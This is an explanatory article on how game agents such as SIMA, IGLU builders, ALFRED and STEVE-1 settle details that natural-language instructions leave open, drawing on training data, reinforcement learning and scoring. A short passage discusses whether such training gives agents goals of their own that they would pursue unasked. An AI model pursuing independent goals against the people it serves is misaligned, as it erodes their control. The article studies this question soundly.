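# How instruction-following game agents fill in underspecified natural-language goals

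## The agents, and what their instructions leave out

An instruction-following game agent is an AI system that carries out commands written in ordinary language in a video game or simulated 3D world. A player types "collect wood" or "put a clean mug in the coffee maker", and the agent moves about and handles objects until it finishes or runs out of time.

People leave a lot out of the commands they give game agents. "Build a tower in a corner" doesn't specify the tower's height, its colour or which corner to use, so something other than the command has to determine them. Three families of agents are useful for studying how this happens because they differ in what input they receive, what they can do and who decides whether they succeeded.

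### SIMA, IGLU and ALFRED

SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) is a Google DeepMind project. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which was trained on recordings of people playing in a range of environments, including the commercial games No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. The agent sees the same screen as a human player, receives a text instruction, and responds with key presses and mouse movements. It has no access to the game's internal records. Most of its instructions take less than about ten seconds to carry out. *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the successor, reports that the first version had more than 600 skills, such as "turn left" and "climb the ladder".

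Success is hard to judge in commercial games because they don't record whether a player has completed a task like making a pile of rocks. In the research environments, which DeepMind controls, a program checks the true state of the world. In No Man's Sky and Valheim, text-recognition software looks for on-screen messages that signal a finished task. For the many tasks that neither method covers, experts with at least 16 hours in the game watch the video, typically five to a recording. They are told to fail an agent that does something irrelevant first. On one set of No Man's Sky tasks, experienced human players succeeded only 60% of the time, and Abi Raad and colleagues note that 100% may be unattainable because judges disagree on the more ambiguous tasks.

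*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a second version of the agent built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, so it can also write out reasoning, talk with the player and ask a question when a request is ambiguous.

IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment) was a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021 and 2022. It was based on an older two-player Minecraft game, described in *BAP v2* (2025). An architect who sees a target structure has to explain it to a builder who doesn't, sometimes in messages as terse as "now a yellow 6". In the competition's building track, a program plays the builder. In *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2022), the builder program receives a small first-person picture, a map of the building zone, a count of its blocks, its own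 position and the dialogue so far. The program can move, turn, place a block in one of six colours, or break one.

The 2021 environment rewarded the builder for overlap with the target, using the best match across every shift and rotation of the structure. In an empty zone, a perfect tower therefore earned the same reward in any corner. A red tower in place of a blue one presumably earned less, since the map records each block's colour. It is unclear whether the 2022 edition still used the best match. Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) print a scoring procedure in *IDAT* that looks for it, but they also say that their automatic metrics take no account of shifts.

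*ALFRED* sets household tasks in a simulated home. Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019) used a planning program to produce 8,055 demonstrations in 120 rooms, then paid online workers to watch the videos and write more than 25,000 instructions for them. The agent receives a first-person view, a goal such as "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker", and step-by-step directions. It picks one action at a time from 13: five for moving and looking, seven for handling objects, and one for stopping. To handle an object, it must also mark that object's pixels in its view. At the end, the simulator checks the state of the room against a list of conditions. For "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", any heated slice on any counter meets them.

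So the test determines which choices are acceptable when an instruction leaves out a detail. ALFRED accepts any mug. IGLU's 2021 reward accepted any position in an empty zone but apparently only one colour. In SIMA, five people watching a video often decide.

Many of these agents fail often, which makes their behavior hard to interpret. The best builder of 2022 scored 0.254 out of 1 on overlap with the target, and ALFRED's first models completed under 5% of their tasks, while people completed 91%. SIMA 2 is much stronger, and roughly doubles its predecessor's success rate and performs close to the level of human players in the games it trained on. When a weaker agent builds a tower in an odd place, that may be a choice it makes regularly, or the agent may just be unable to steer.

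### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing detail

An instruction is underspecified if several different outcomes would satisfy it. This can happen in more than one way.

A command is ambiguous when its words support two or more distinct readings. One IGLU annotator wrote "Place two orange blocks above and below the leftmost orange block", which could mean two blocks in total or four. (The person who had to build it asked about a different part of the message altogether.)

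Vagueness is the lack of a sharp boundary. Abi Raad and colleagues give the example "Make a pile of rocks to mark this spot". This instruction has only one reading, and everybody knows roughly what would count. But no particular number of rocks is the smallest that makes a pile, and a better grasp of English would not settle the number.

Instructions can also omit details. "Place four blocks to the east of the highest block, horizontally" gives the number and position of the blocks but not their color, so the builder who received it asked, "Which color blocks?"

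Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, separate ambiguity from missing information in much the same way. They adapted 48 computer tasks so that the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing, and collected 20,160 runs from language-model agents. Missing information lowered success more than ambiguity did in all three areas. They scored agents against the original task, including requirements the agents never saw, so an agent that responded sensibly to the reduced request could still fail.

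The field has no settled vocabulary. In *VagueBench*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) call an ALFRED instruction "vague" when they have cut unnecessary words from it, as when "heat up the bread with the microwave" becomes "heat the bread". Human annotators confirmed that each shortened instruction still had one clear meaning, but success across six agents fell by about a fifth in relative terms. Agents can evidently fail on a short instruction even when it leaves nothing important unspecified. However, at least one cut does seem to leave something unspecified. It removes the counter from "place the cup on the counter next to the microwave", and Qu and colleagues say this kind of cut enlarges the set of feasible solutions.

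People also disagree about which commands are incomplete. Annotators marked 1,056 of IGLU's 8,136 single-step instructions as unclear, about 13%. When Mohanty and colleagues reassessed 100 of the instructions, three annotators reached only what statisticians call "fair" agreement. The other 87% may also leave things out, because a reader who fills a gap without noticing it will call the instruction clear.

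### "Build a tower in a corner"

An open detail is a property of the outcome that the instruction does not specify, such as colour, number, place or choice of object. A completion is the full goal the agent acts on once it has settled every open detail. A default is the completion an agent chooses most often when neither the instruction nor the conversation favours one.

Suppose an IGLU builder stands in an empty zone, eleven blocks by eleven and nine high, and receives the command "build a tower in a corner". It has at least the following to settle:

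- How tall the tower should be. "Tower" is vague here: two blocks seems too few and nine is surely enough.
- How wide it should be, since both a single column and a block of four columns could pass for a tower.
- Which of the six colours to use, and whether to mix them.
- Which of the four corners to build in.
- What counts as being in the corner: the outermost cell only, or anywhere near it. If other blocks already stand in the zone, "a corner" also becomes ambiguous, because it might mean a corner of the existing structure.
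- When to stop.

A sample command from Kiseleva and colleagues, "in about the middle, build a column five tall", fixes the column's height and width and gives its rough location, but doesn't specify its colour.

A builder that carries on after the fourth block changes the tower's height, so it also has to know when to stop. This is easy to overlook because stopping doesn't look like a property of the tower. ALFRED's agents have an explicit stop action. In IGLU's 2021 set-up, a separate trained model judged when the current step was finished, and a simulated architect then issued the next one, which took much of the decision away from the builder. The SIMA Team added periods of inactivity to some of SIMA 2's training examples so that the agent would stay still after completing a task. Some of their tests also limit how many actions it may take once the task is done.

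Even a strict reading of the command allows many completions. If the tower must be a single-colour column, one block wide and two to nine blocks tall, in an outermost corner cell, there are 4 corners × 6 colours × 8 heights = 192 possibilities. If the colours may vary from block to block, there are 4 × (6² + 6³ + … + 6⁹), or about 48 million. A builder that picked evenly among the 192 single-colour columns would produce each one about once in 192 attempts. If half of its towers are blue, four blocks high and in the north-east corner, then that combination is its default.

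Some designers prevent the agent from asking about missing details. *MineCEraft* (2026), which tests language models as Minecraft builders, uses a standing prompt that forbids questions about dimensions or location and tells the model to start building immediately from its current position. Because this wording largely determines the location, any pattern in where these models build may be due more to the prompt than to the model.

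### How the agents learn what to do

An agent chooses its actions using a policy, a function that maps what the agent sees and reads to probabilities over actions. We write π(a | o, x) for the probability of action a, given the observation o and the instruction x. The policy gives probabilities for the next small move, such as a step forward, a left turn or a mouse click, and it need not contain any entry for "corner". The agent reaches the corner through a long series of these moves, so researchers generally have to find a default by running the agent many times and counting outcomes.

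Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the actions people took in recorded demonstrations. The training program gives the policy the screen and the instruction from a recording, then adjusts it to make the key the player pressed more probable. The first SIMA learned to act this way. ALFRED's first models learned in nearly the same way, but a planning program generated their demonstrations and people wrote only the instructions.

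In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. A scoring rule turns the result of its actions into a number (the reward), and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. In IGLU's 2021 environment, a builder got +2 whenever its structure came closer to the target and −2 whenever it moved further away. SIMA 2 first learned to imitate gameplay, most of it human, and then used reinforcement learning to practise tasks whose success a program could verify.

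### Two explanations for a default

Suppose a builder puts its tower in the north-east corner nine times out of ten. One possible explanation is that the players in the recordings mostly went to that corner when somebody said "a corner", and the policy learned the pattern. The default would then come from a learned prior, which is a set of expectations, based on training data, about what people mean or do in a given scene.

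The other explanation is that the agent has a preference, meaning a standing tendency to bring about one outcome rather than another, whatever the speaker seems to want. Preference here does not imply feelings or awareness. Both explanations fit the same nine towers out of ten, so counting towers under a single command cannot show which is right.

It also matters whether the speaker has a particular corner in mind. An IGLU architect with a target on the screen has one in mind, but somebody who says "a corner" in an ordinary game may not care which. In that case the agent has no intention to guess, although it must still build somewhere.

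Few people will mind which corner the agent picks, but the choice bears on a wider disagreement about general agents. Some people expect that training a system to follow anybody's instructions, across many tasks and settings, will produce skill at following instructions and little else. Others expect such training to give the system goals of its own, which it would pursue even when nobody had asked it to. Developers' descriptions do not help much to settle this. Google DeepMind writes that SIMA 2 can "think about its goals", but the goals in the company's examples come from the player. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of cooperating language models, describes a builder that has "by design, no independent goal" toward the target structure. That phrase describes the role the designers assigned and the information they withheld, not the tendencies of the underlying model, and *CRAFT* acknowledges in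 the same passage that the builder's own reasoning may introduce variation.

A capable agent would probably obey a fully specified command whether or not it had preferences of its own, so such commands reveal little about these tendencies. If a command leaves a detail open, the agent can act on a preference without disobeying. Unfortunately, the same choices also reflect the habits of the people who supplied the training data.

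## How training turns missing details into defaults

A behavior-cloned agent learns which corner "a corner" means only from recordings of players who each chose one for their own reasons.

### Averaging over other people's goals

Suppose the recordings used for behavioural cloning contain 100 moments with the same screen and instruction, and the player turned left in 55 of them. The policy predicts these moments best by giving "turn left" a probability of 0.55. With enough data and a large enough network, the policy's probability π(a | o, x) matches how often players took action a when they saw screen o and had instruction x.

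Those players weren't acting at random. One wanted the north-east corner, another wanted the south-west, and neither wish appears in the recording. Write g for the full goal a player had in mind, open details included. Grouping the players by goal gives:

π(a | o, x) = Σ_g p(g | o, x) π(a | o, g)

Σ_g sums over every possible goal. p(g | o, x) is the share of players who had goal g, among those who saw scene o and had instruction x. π(a | o, g) is the probability that a player pursuing goal g takes action a in scene o. The formula holds if the instruction affects a player's actions only through the goal, which is roughly true for "build a tower in a corner".

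The middle term, p(g | o, x), determines how the agent fills in missing details. If a command specifies every detail, this term is close to 1 for a single goal, and the other goals barely affect the average. If the command leaves a detail open, the probability spreads over several goals in whatever proportions the training data contain. No programmer chose those proportions, and the network needn't have any component that computes them. It learns only the left-hand side of the formula, which already includes the averaging because players with different goals supplied the examples.

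*Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues, 2017) describes the same average for simulated robots that received no instructions. The robots learned from unlabeled demonstrations that mixed several skills, such as reaching for different targets. A policy that averaged over these skills would have been hard to direct, so the researchers added an input whose value selected one skill.

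By Bayes' rule, the middle term, p(g | o, x), is proportional to p(g | o) × p(x | o, g). The first factor is how often people in this scene want g, and the second is how often someone who wants g would put it in these words. If people who want a red tower nearly always say "red", a command without a colour rarely comes from one of them. A clone will then build few red towers when no colour is given, even if red towers are common in the recordings.

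### Four corners, with invented numbers

In an invented example, demonstrators told to build "in a corner" go to the nearest corner 55% of the time and to each of the other three 15% of the time. A perfect clone that samples its actions from its learned probabilities would build about 550 of 1,000 towers in the nearest corner and about 150 in each of the others.

A researcher who counts towers by compass direction can misread or miss this default. If the builder always starts in the same spot, the nearest corner is always the same one, and the agent will seem to favour, say, the north-east. If the starting positions are spread evenly over the zone, each compass corner gets 25% of the towers (¼ × 55% + ¾ × 15%), and the researcher will see no default.

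Designers can also make a policy greedy, so that it always takes the most probable action. If each corner requires a different first move, the builder's chance of going to the nearest corner rises from 55% to 100%. An intermediate setting, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, would raise it to about 82%. Either way, the agent's choices vary much less than those of the people it learned from.

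However, a greedy builder chooses the most likely move, not the most likely corner. Suppose instead that 40% of people choose the nearest corner, which is to the left, and 20% choose each of the other three, which are all reached by first stepping forward. Stepping forward then has a probability of 60%, so a greedy builder would do that and might never build in the most popular corner.

The builder also has to stay with one corner once it has set off. If a left turn leads towards the nearest corner and one other, then under the original numbers 79% of players who turned left (55 out of 70) were heading for the nearest corner and 21% for the other. A policy that can see its own earlier moves will shift its probabilities to match, which keeps it from wandering about. This inference was sound in the recordings because the players knew where they were going, but the agent makes it from its own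 left turn, which was a random draw.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this mistake a self-delusion. In their example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from the expert's recordings, but doesn't know where the prize is, picks a box at random. It then assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, when the correct probability is one half. They also show that drawing an action from the average is equivalent to drawing a goal first and then acting as an expert with that goal would. A cloned builder therefore in effect picks a corner at random and then acts as though someone had asked for that corner.

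Treating its own choice of corner as evidence about the goal does no harm if any corner will do. If the speaker has a particular corner in mind, the builder becomes more confident in its guess without having learned anything. An agent's persistence with a corner is therefore poor evidence that it prefers that corner. Ortega and colleagues propose that the agent update its beliefs about the goal only on the effects of its actions, not on the actions themselves. They note that the problem shrinks when the observations already identify the task, as a fully specified command would.

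### Rewards that are the same for every corner

Suppose the agent learns by reinforcement, and a program gives a reward of 1 for a tower in any corner and 0 for anything else. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that such a reward is the same for every valid outcome. A policy that always builds in the north-east gets as much reward as one that uses the four corners equally or one that keeps the human 55/15/15/15 split, so something other than the reward has to determine which policy the agent learns.

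Pressure to finish quickly is one possible source of defaults. Many reinforcement-learning methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γ^t, where γ is slightly less than 1. In IGLU's eleven-by-eleven zone, a builder told to build a tower in a corner might stand 5 steps from the nearest corner and 15 from the farthest. With γ = 0.99, and ignoring building time, the discounted reward is about 0.95 for the nearest corner and 0.86 for the farthest, so a fully trained policy would choose the nearest every time. A time limit has a similar effect, because the agent is more likely to run out of time on a longer walk.

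The policy an agent starts with can also determine its defaults. Reinforcement learning for these agents usually starts from a cloned policy, and designers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the agent's score as its probabilities move away from those of the starting policy. Suppose the cloned policy builds in the nearest corner 44% of the time, builds in each of the other three corners 12% of the time, and fails the remaining 20%. Dymetman proves that, as the penalty's weight shrinks towards zero, the ideal policy approaches the original one with the failures removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. The nearest corner then gets 44/80 = 55% and each of the others gets 12/80 = 15%. In this ideal case, reinforcement learning eliminates the failures but keeps the builder's relative preferences among the corners.

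Without a penalty, small leads tend to grow. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that in an idealised learner the push an outcome receives equals its current probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. With a success rate of 80%, every corner has an advantage of 0.2. But the nearest corner gets a push of 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.088 and each of the others only 0.024, so the nearest corner's lead grows, which increases its next push. If the corners had started almost level, random differences at initialisation would have determined which one came to dominate.

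Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one outcome is unavoidable, but when the rewards are equal it is slower than this suggests, because the advantage shrinks towards zero as failures disappear. Starting from the figures above and treating all failures as one outcome, their update rule raises the nearest corner's share of successful towers from 55% to roughly 80% by the time the failure rate has fallen to 1%. This is a large distortion, though some towers are still built elsewhere.

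Sinha and colleagues' grid experiment closely resembles the corner problem. An agent starts at one end of a two-dimensional grid and moves one step at a time until it decides to stop. Four symmetric regions of the grid give high rewards. An agent trained with GRPO, a standard method, put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for varied behaviour. When the researchers divided each outcome's reward by how often the agent was currently reaching it, the agent spread its probability across all four. The regions lie at different distances from the start, so the favoured region may have gained an early advantage by being closer.

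It is less clear how well a KL penalty protects variety in practice. Dymetman expects problems because a real network can usually only approximate the ideal policy. In one toy example with three valid outcomes, one policy produces a valid outcome 93% of the time and stays close to the original proportions, while another does so 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single outcome. When the penalty is light enough, the second policy scores better.

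*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares KL penalties with a method that replays correct solutions found earlier in training, and reports mixed results on a small language model. On one task, PantryPlan, the model's diversity score was 0.91 before training, 0.93 with the heaviest penalty and 0.56 with replay. The penalty also gave a slightly higher success rate than replay. On another task, MathIR, the model found a correct answer within eight attempts only 21% of the time with the same penalty, compared with 82% with replay. The model isn't a game agent, but it was trained with the same kind of pass-or-fail reward. So after reinforcement learning, a builder's default could be a human habit, an exaggerated human habit or an accident, and its success rate isn't enough to tell which.

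### How Google DeepMind collected SIMA's data

In the corner example, every demonstrator heard the instruction before acting, but in part of SIMA's training data, the instructions were added after play had ended.

For this part of the data, one person plays freely and later writes descriptions of what they did, matched to particular frames. *SIMA 2* acknowledges that these descriptions are "not causally tied to the player's intent". For example, a player might build a blue tower in a corner because blue blocks were at hand, and afterwards write "build a tower in the corner". The policy learns to associate those words with blue in similar scenes, although nobody had asked for a tower or had to guess what a speaker wanted. With data like these, p(g | o, x) reflects what people do without instructions and how they later describe it.

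Both versions of SIMA also learned from pairs of players, in which a setter watches the game and gives instructions while a solver controls the character. The instruction always comes first, so the solver has to interpret it, and p(g | o, x) reflects how one person understands another. Abi Raad and colleagues had the two players share a single view of the game, which probably encourages short commands, since the setter needn't mention what both can see. A setter who dislikes the result can also give another instruction, so some recordings may contain corrections of bad guesses.

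The same words can therefore teach an agent different defaults, depending on the training data. An agent trained on free play learns to guess what players do in a given scene, while one trained on setter-solver pairs learns something closer to guessing what a speaker means. SIMA is trained on both, and it's hard to tell which source a default came from by observing only the finished agent.

The developers of SIMA 2 also collected episodes they call game-tasks. In each one, a player loads a saved game, reads an instruction such as "Craft a stone axe", and plays until time runs out or they judge that they have succeeded. The recording includes that judgement, so these episodes are good evidence of when people think they should stop. If several players attempt the same task from the same saved game, their recordings come close to a direct sample of p(g | o, x).

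Processing recordings after they are collected can remove the context that specified a detail. The developers cut most of SIMA 2's recordings into shorter stretches, each with a single instruction. Suppose a setter says "fetch the blue blocks" and then "now build a tower". After the cut, the second stretch shows a player building in blue in response to a command that mentions no colour. The policy may learn from this to build with whatever it is holding. Gemini models added further labels, along with a smaller set of synthetic reasoning and dialogue.

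SIMA 2's reinforcement learning then uses tasks that each consist of a starting state, an instruction and a program that checks for success. Contractors supplied many of the tasks by starting at random points in a game, looking around and suggesting things a player could do from there. The developers found more by running the checking programs over recordings of human play to find moments when someone had completed a task, then pairing each moment with a nearby game state. They then dropped tasks that a person couldn't finish within a set time.

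This selection favours nearby goals. If the instruction is "collect wood" and the checker accepts wood from any tree, the agent has little reason to walk past the first tree it sees. Some tasks have extra rewards meant to improve instruction-following, which could favour particular completions, but only for details the designers thought to reward. SIMA 2's headline results are success rates, which wouldn't change if the agent started choosing the same kind of tree every time.

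### STEVE-1 and its separate model for filling gaps

In SIMA, the choice of goal is hidden inside one network. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) built a Minecraft agent that keeps that choice separate. STEVE-1 is an early system that cost only about $60 to train, but its design makes the averaging formula unusually easy to see.

It consists of two models. The first, which they call the prior, turns a text instruction y into a visual goal z. The second is a policy that pursues z using the keyboard and mouse. The goal z is a list of numbers that stands for a 16-frame clip, less than a second of play. An existing model called MineCLIP produces these numbers. Its makers trained it on Minecraft videos and their transcripts, so that a clip and a text that fit each other receive similar numbers. When a player types an instruction, the prior draws one z from the distribution p(z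 | y), and the policy then acts on that z and on what it sees. Averaged over all the goals the prior might draw, the agent's behaviour is:

p(τ | y) = Σ_z p(z | y) p(τ | z)

Here τ is the whole run of play. The sum is strictly an integral, since z can vary continuously. This is the earlier formula with z in place of g, except that the term that fills in the missing details is now a model researchers can inspect and replace.

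The policy learned through hindsight labelling, which means writing or computing the instruction after the behaviour it describes. Lifshitz and colleagues began with a model that had already learned to imitate players from 70,000 hours of Minecraft video. They then took 54 million frames of play, about a month's worth, and had a program do the labelling:

1. Start at some point in a recording and jump ahead by a random amount, between 15 and 200 time steps (at most about ten seconds).
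2. Compute z for the 16 frames that end there.
3. Record that z as the goal for every step leading up to that moment, then jump ahead again.

The policy learned to predict the player's actions given these goals. Training was so cheap because this method needs no text. The method also treats whatever happened as what the player intended. For example, if a player falls into a lake on the way to a tree, the policy gets several seconds of training in how to reach a lake.

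Only STEVE-1's prior needed language data for training. The researchers wrote instructions by hand for 2,000 clips, which covered about 27 minutes of play. They had a language model write 8,000 more, and for each of the 10,000 texts they used MineCLIP to find the five closest clips in a sample of the recordings. What STEVE-1 does when told to "build a tower" therefore depends on which clips the labellers happened to see and which ones MineCLIP matched to similar words. It also depends on MineCLIP's own training, since the agent could still dig holes and collect dirt after the researchers removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig" and retrained the prior.

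A video clip settles details that a sentence can leave open. A video of a tower has to show what the tower is made of, and the one that Lifshitz and colleagues used as a visual goal showed logs. Given this clip directly, without the prior, the agent sometimes gathered logs before it built a small tower, probably because of the logs in the clip, the researchers think. They also found that if a clip showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, the agent avoided breaking blocks. Many automatically matched clips were like this, so the researchers shifted each one eight time steps later in the recording, which was enough to change whether the agent treated hitting a block or breaking it as the goal.

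A significant weakness of the prior is that it doesn't take the current game scene as input. It models p(z | y) rather than p(z | o, y), so it would draw from the same range of towers whether the player was holding dirt or standing in a forest. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest that conditioning the prior on the scene might help close the gap they found between text goals and visual ones.

Extra words in the prompt greatly change the outcome. Told to "get dirt", the agent collected about 9 pieces on average in two and a half minutes. It collected about 27 when the prompt was "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt". The experiment doesn't show exactly why, because the longer prompt repeats the request and also asks for more. But "get dirt" doesn't specify a quantity, so about nine pieces was the agent's default.

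The policy can also change a detail that the goal specified. Shown a clip of somebody punching a cow, STEVE-1 might run to the nearest animal of any kind and punch it, though such mistakes became rarer with more training data. In tests with visual goals, it broke wood more often than leaves when asked for leaves, and explored more than it swam when asked to swim. It also tended to ignore its goal and play as usual. To counter this, the researchers used classifier-free guidance, which pushes the policy's action scores away from what it would do with no goal.

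### When similar instructions blur together

An agent that can't tell two instructions apart will average over the goals of both. If it can't distinguish "build a red tower" from "build a blue tower", it treats the colour as unspecified even though the speaker named one. An observer might then attribute the agent's colour choices to a default for towers of unspecified colour, when the agent actually failed to process the colour word.

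In *DAIL*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) isolated this problem in a small grid world with ten possible destinations. Each instruction was a number randomly assigned to a destination, so the agent had to learn every meaning from examples. The training data always contained 1,024 recordings of random movement, while the number of instructions rose from 1 to 512. With fewer than about 16 instructions, an agent trained with CQL, a standard learning method, reached the right destination most of the time. Success fell sharply as the number of instructions grew, because the average number of recordings per instruction dropped from 64 with 16 instructions to 2 with 512. Doubling the size of the network did not solve the problem.

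Numbers are a harsh test because an agent can't tell from the numbers themselves that 37 and 212 mean the same thing, whereas "grab the key" and "pick up the key" share words and much of their meaning. But real data are also sparse. Xie and colleagues' ALFRED experiments had 97,896 recordings and 53,442 different instructions, or fewer than two recordings per instruction on average.

Their remedy has two parts. First, their learner estimates the full distribution of rewards that an action could lead to under a given instruction, rather than only the average, as an ordinary learner of this type does, because two tasks can have the same average reward but different distributions. Second, they trained the network to match each recording with its own instruction and to reject instructions taken from elsewhere in the data, which forces it to represent different instructions differently.

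They tested the method on BabyAI, a grid world with commands such as "put the yellow key next to a green ball". On combinations of task and object missing from the training data, their agent succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 73% for CQL and 74% for a form of behavioural cloning. Success rates improved the most on commands to put one object next to another, from about 27% to 49%. These commands name two objects, so the agent has twice as many descriptions to confuse. The gain was smaller on ALFRED tasks that only involved walking to a described place, where the agent succeeded 57% of the time on the validation set, against 52% for the best alternative.

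Another approach is to start with a model already trained on language. The first SIMA learned language from scratch, so it could follow only the vocabulary in its annotated gameplay. SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, which can already recognize phrases that mean the same thing. Although all of SIMA 2's gameplay training was in English, it can carry out instructions in French, German and Mandarin.

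## Colour, number and place: the defaults of block builders

Defaults are easy to study in block builders because a finished structure is a list of cells and colours. If a command names no colour, anyone can check the list to see which colour the builder used.

### What people leave out

IGLU's single-step instructions come from an unusual procedure. An annotator started from a half-finished structure, built whatever they liked for one minute, and then wrote an instruction that should let somebody else rebuild it. This is hindsight labelling done by hand, since the writer had already settled every detail and only had to decide which ones to mention. Another annotator then read the instruction and either followed it or marked it as unclear and asked a question. (IGLU also ran a contest on when and what to ask.)

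Mohanty and colleagues report that annotators marked 13% of instructions as unclear, and that most of the questions about these concerned colour, direction, the number of blocks, or which existing blocks to change. One instruction was to destroy three stacked red blocks, but the stack had four. Another was to destroy two purple blocks, but the writer didn't specify which two.

Mohanty and colleagues don't report how many questions fell under each heading, so their figures can't show whether people omit colour more often than place. Each unclear instruction also comes with only one question, even if it leaves several details open.

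The 13% probably understates how much people leave out in ordinary play. The writers knew a stranger would have to rebuild their work, and used 18 words on average. The researchers also discarded instructions of fewer than five words, so "build a tower" would not be in the data.

People write much shorter commands when they are playing with a bot than when they make up commands from a description of it. *CraftAssist Instruction Parsing* (Srinet, Jernite and colleagues, 2020) collected both kinds for a Minecraft assistant built at Facebook, now Meta. The made-up commands averaged 7.3 words, and those typed by people in the game with the bot averaged 3.4. The players' commands also contained less information. When annotators divided each command into pieces such as the action, the object and the location, the players' commands had about 4.9 pieces and the made-up ones 6.7. Some of this gap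 may exist because the two groups asked for different kinds of action.

The Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, which inspired IGLU, is closer to ordinary conversation. It contains 509 games in which an architect typed freely to a human builder. For *BAP v2*, annotators went through 1,616 stretches of building from these games and judged whether the builder could have known what to build. In 418 of them, about 26%, the builder couldn't have. Sometimes the architect had given no new instruction, or hadn't finished giving one. In other cases the instruction was something like "build a rectangle to the right of that", which doesn't specify the rectangle's size, colour, orientation or distance. The human builders went ahead anyway, so these stretches are probably the corpus's best evidence of people's own defaults.

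### Scoring a builder against one person's tower

Researchers use the corpus to train and test automated builders. The builder reads a game up to some point and has to predict the blocks that the human builder placed or removed next. The usual score is net-action F1:

1. List the human's moves and the model's moves. Each move has a type (place or remove), a colour and a cell.
2. Cancel every block that a builder placed and then removed again, since people often use temporary blocks as supports.
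3. Count the matches, meaning moves with the same type, the same colour and the same cell.
4. Divide the matches by the number of moves the model made (precision, P) and by the number the human made (recall, R).
5. Combine the two as F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose an architect types "build a red tower of five blocks in a corner", and the human builder uses the north-east corner. A model that builds a perfect tower in the north-west corner has no matches and scores 0. A model that builds in the north-east corner but adds a sixth block has a precision of 5/6 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.91 despite getting the height wrong. *Nebula* (Chaturvedi, Thompson and Asher, 2024) describes the same flaw and notes that it limits how high any builder can score on this corpus.

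The people in the recordings finished a game once their structure matched the target, wherever it stood in the zone and whichever way it faced. The architects knew this, and *BAP v2* suggests this is one reason they often didn't say where to put the first blocks. The score therefore penalises a model for choices of position and orientation that the human builders were free to make.

It also rewards copying people's habits. Take the invented example from the previous section, in which people choose the nearest corner 55% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. Suppose a model always builds the right tower, and write pᵢ for the probability that the recorded person chose corner i and qᵢ for the probability that the model does. The model's average score is then Σ pᵢqᵢ, which gives:

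- 0.55 if it always uses the nearest corner
- 0.55² + 3 × 0.15² = 0.37 if it copies the human proportions
- 0.25 if it uses the four corners equally
- 0.15 if it always uses one of the less popular corners

All four models obey the command every time, but the one that exaggerates the most common human habit scores highest. Researchers who keep the version of a model with the best F1 will therefore tend to select for that exaggeration. The problem gets worse as the command leaves more details open. If it also names no colour, and 40% of people would use the most popular colour whatever corner they were in, the best possible average falls to 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22.

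The practical effect depends on how often a clear instruction allows several placements. *BAP v2* found 84 such cases among the 1,155 test items it kept, or 7.3%. Almost all arise when the zone is empty, because once a few blocks are standing, people say things like "on top of that". So wrong-corner zeros probably lower a good builder's score by a few hundredths of a point at most. The unclear items matter more. They made up about a quarter of the old test, and a model could score well on them only by guessing what a person would do without enough instruction.

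### What *BAP v2* changes

*BAP v2* drops the 418 unclear items and 43 in which the human builder made a mistake that the researchers couldn't correct. They corrected the mistakes in another 149. For the 84 items with several valid placements, the scoring program now takes the best match across shifts and quarter turns, much as IGLU's 2021 reward did, so a correct structure in the opposite corner gets full marks.

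This removes the reward for copying a person's choice of place on an empty board. It can also be too lenient, because if the command says "in a corner" and the model builds in the middle of the zone, the program will slide the tower into the corner. The new score makes no similar allowance for colour. An instruction that leaves the colour open presumably counts as unclear, which would mean it is no longer in the test.

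The new test is much better than the old one at measuring how well builders follow clear instructions. It is less useful for studying defaults, because the researchers removed most of the cases in which a builder would need one.

*BAP v2* also reports a colour score that ignores where the blocks are and a location score that ignores their colour. It compares three builders: Neural Builder, from 2020; Nebula, a language model trained on the corpus; and Llama-CRAFTS, an extension of Nebula also trained on computer-generated dialogues.

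| Builder | Colour F1 | Location F1 | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Builder | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Nebula | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Llama-CRAFTS | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

All three score far higher on colour than on location, and their overall scores are almost the same as their location scores. The new test is easier than the old one, on which Neural Builder scored only 0.21.

Some of Nebula's trouble with location arises because its input includes the text of the conversation and the earlier moves, but not the builder's position or direction. An instruction like "to your left", which is complete for a person, is therefore underspecified for Nebula. When the researchers trained a model on both the real and the computer-generated dialogues, adding the builder's position and direction raised its overall score from 0.478 to 0.525. With the real dialogues alone, the same addition raised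 it only from 0.470 to 0.476, so the model also needed enough examples to learn to use the information.

Adding altered copies of the training data can also change a builder's defaults. Here the researchers expanded the corpus from 3,709 training examples to 14,836 by adding copies in which they swapped colours at random, rotated structures and replaced words with synonyms. Suppose 60% of players use red when nobody has named a colour. With three recoloured copies for every original, each equally likely to show any of the six colours, red's share of the training data falls to about 28%. A greedy builder would still choose red every time, because the other five colours would have only about 15% each. Rotation should weaken a habit of using one compass corner in much the same way.

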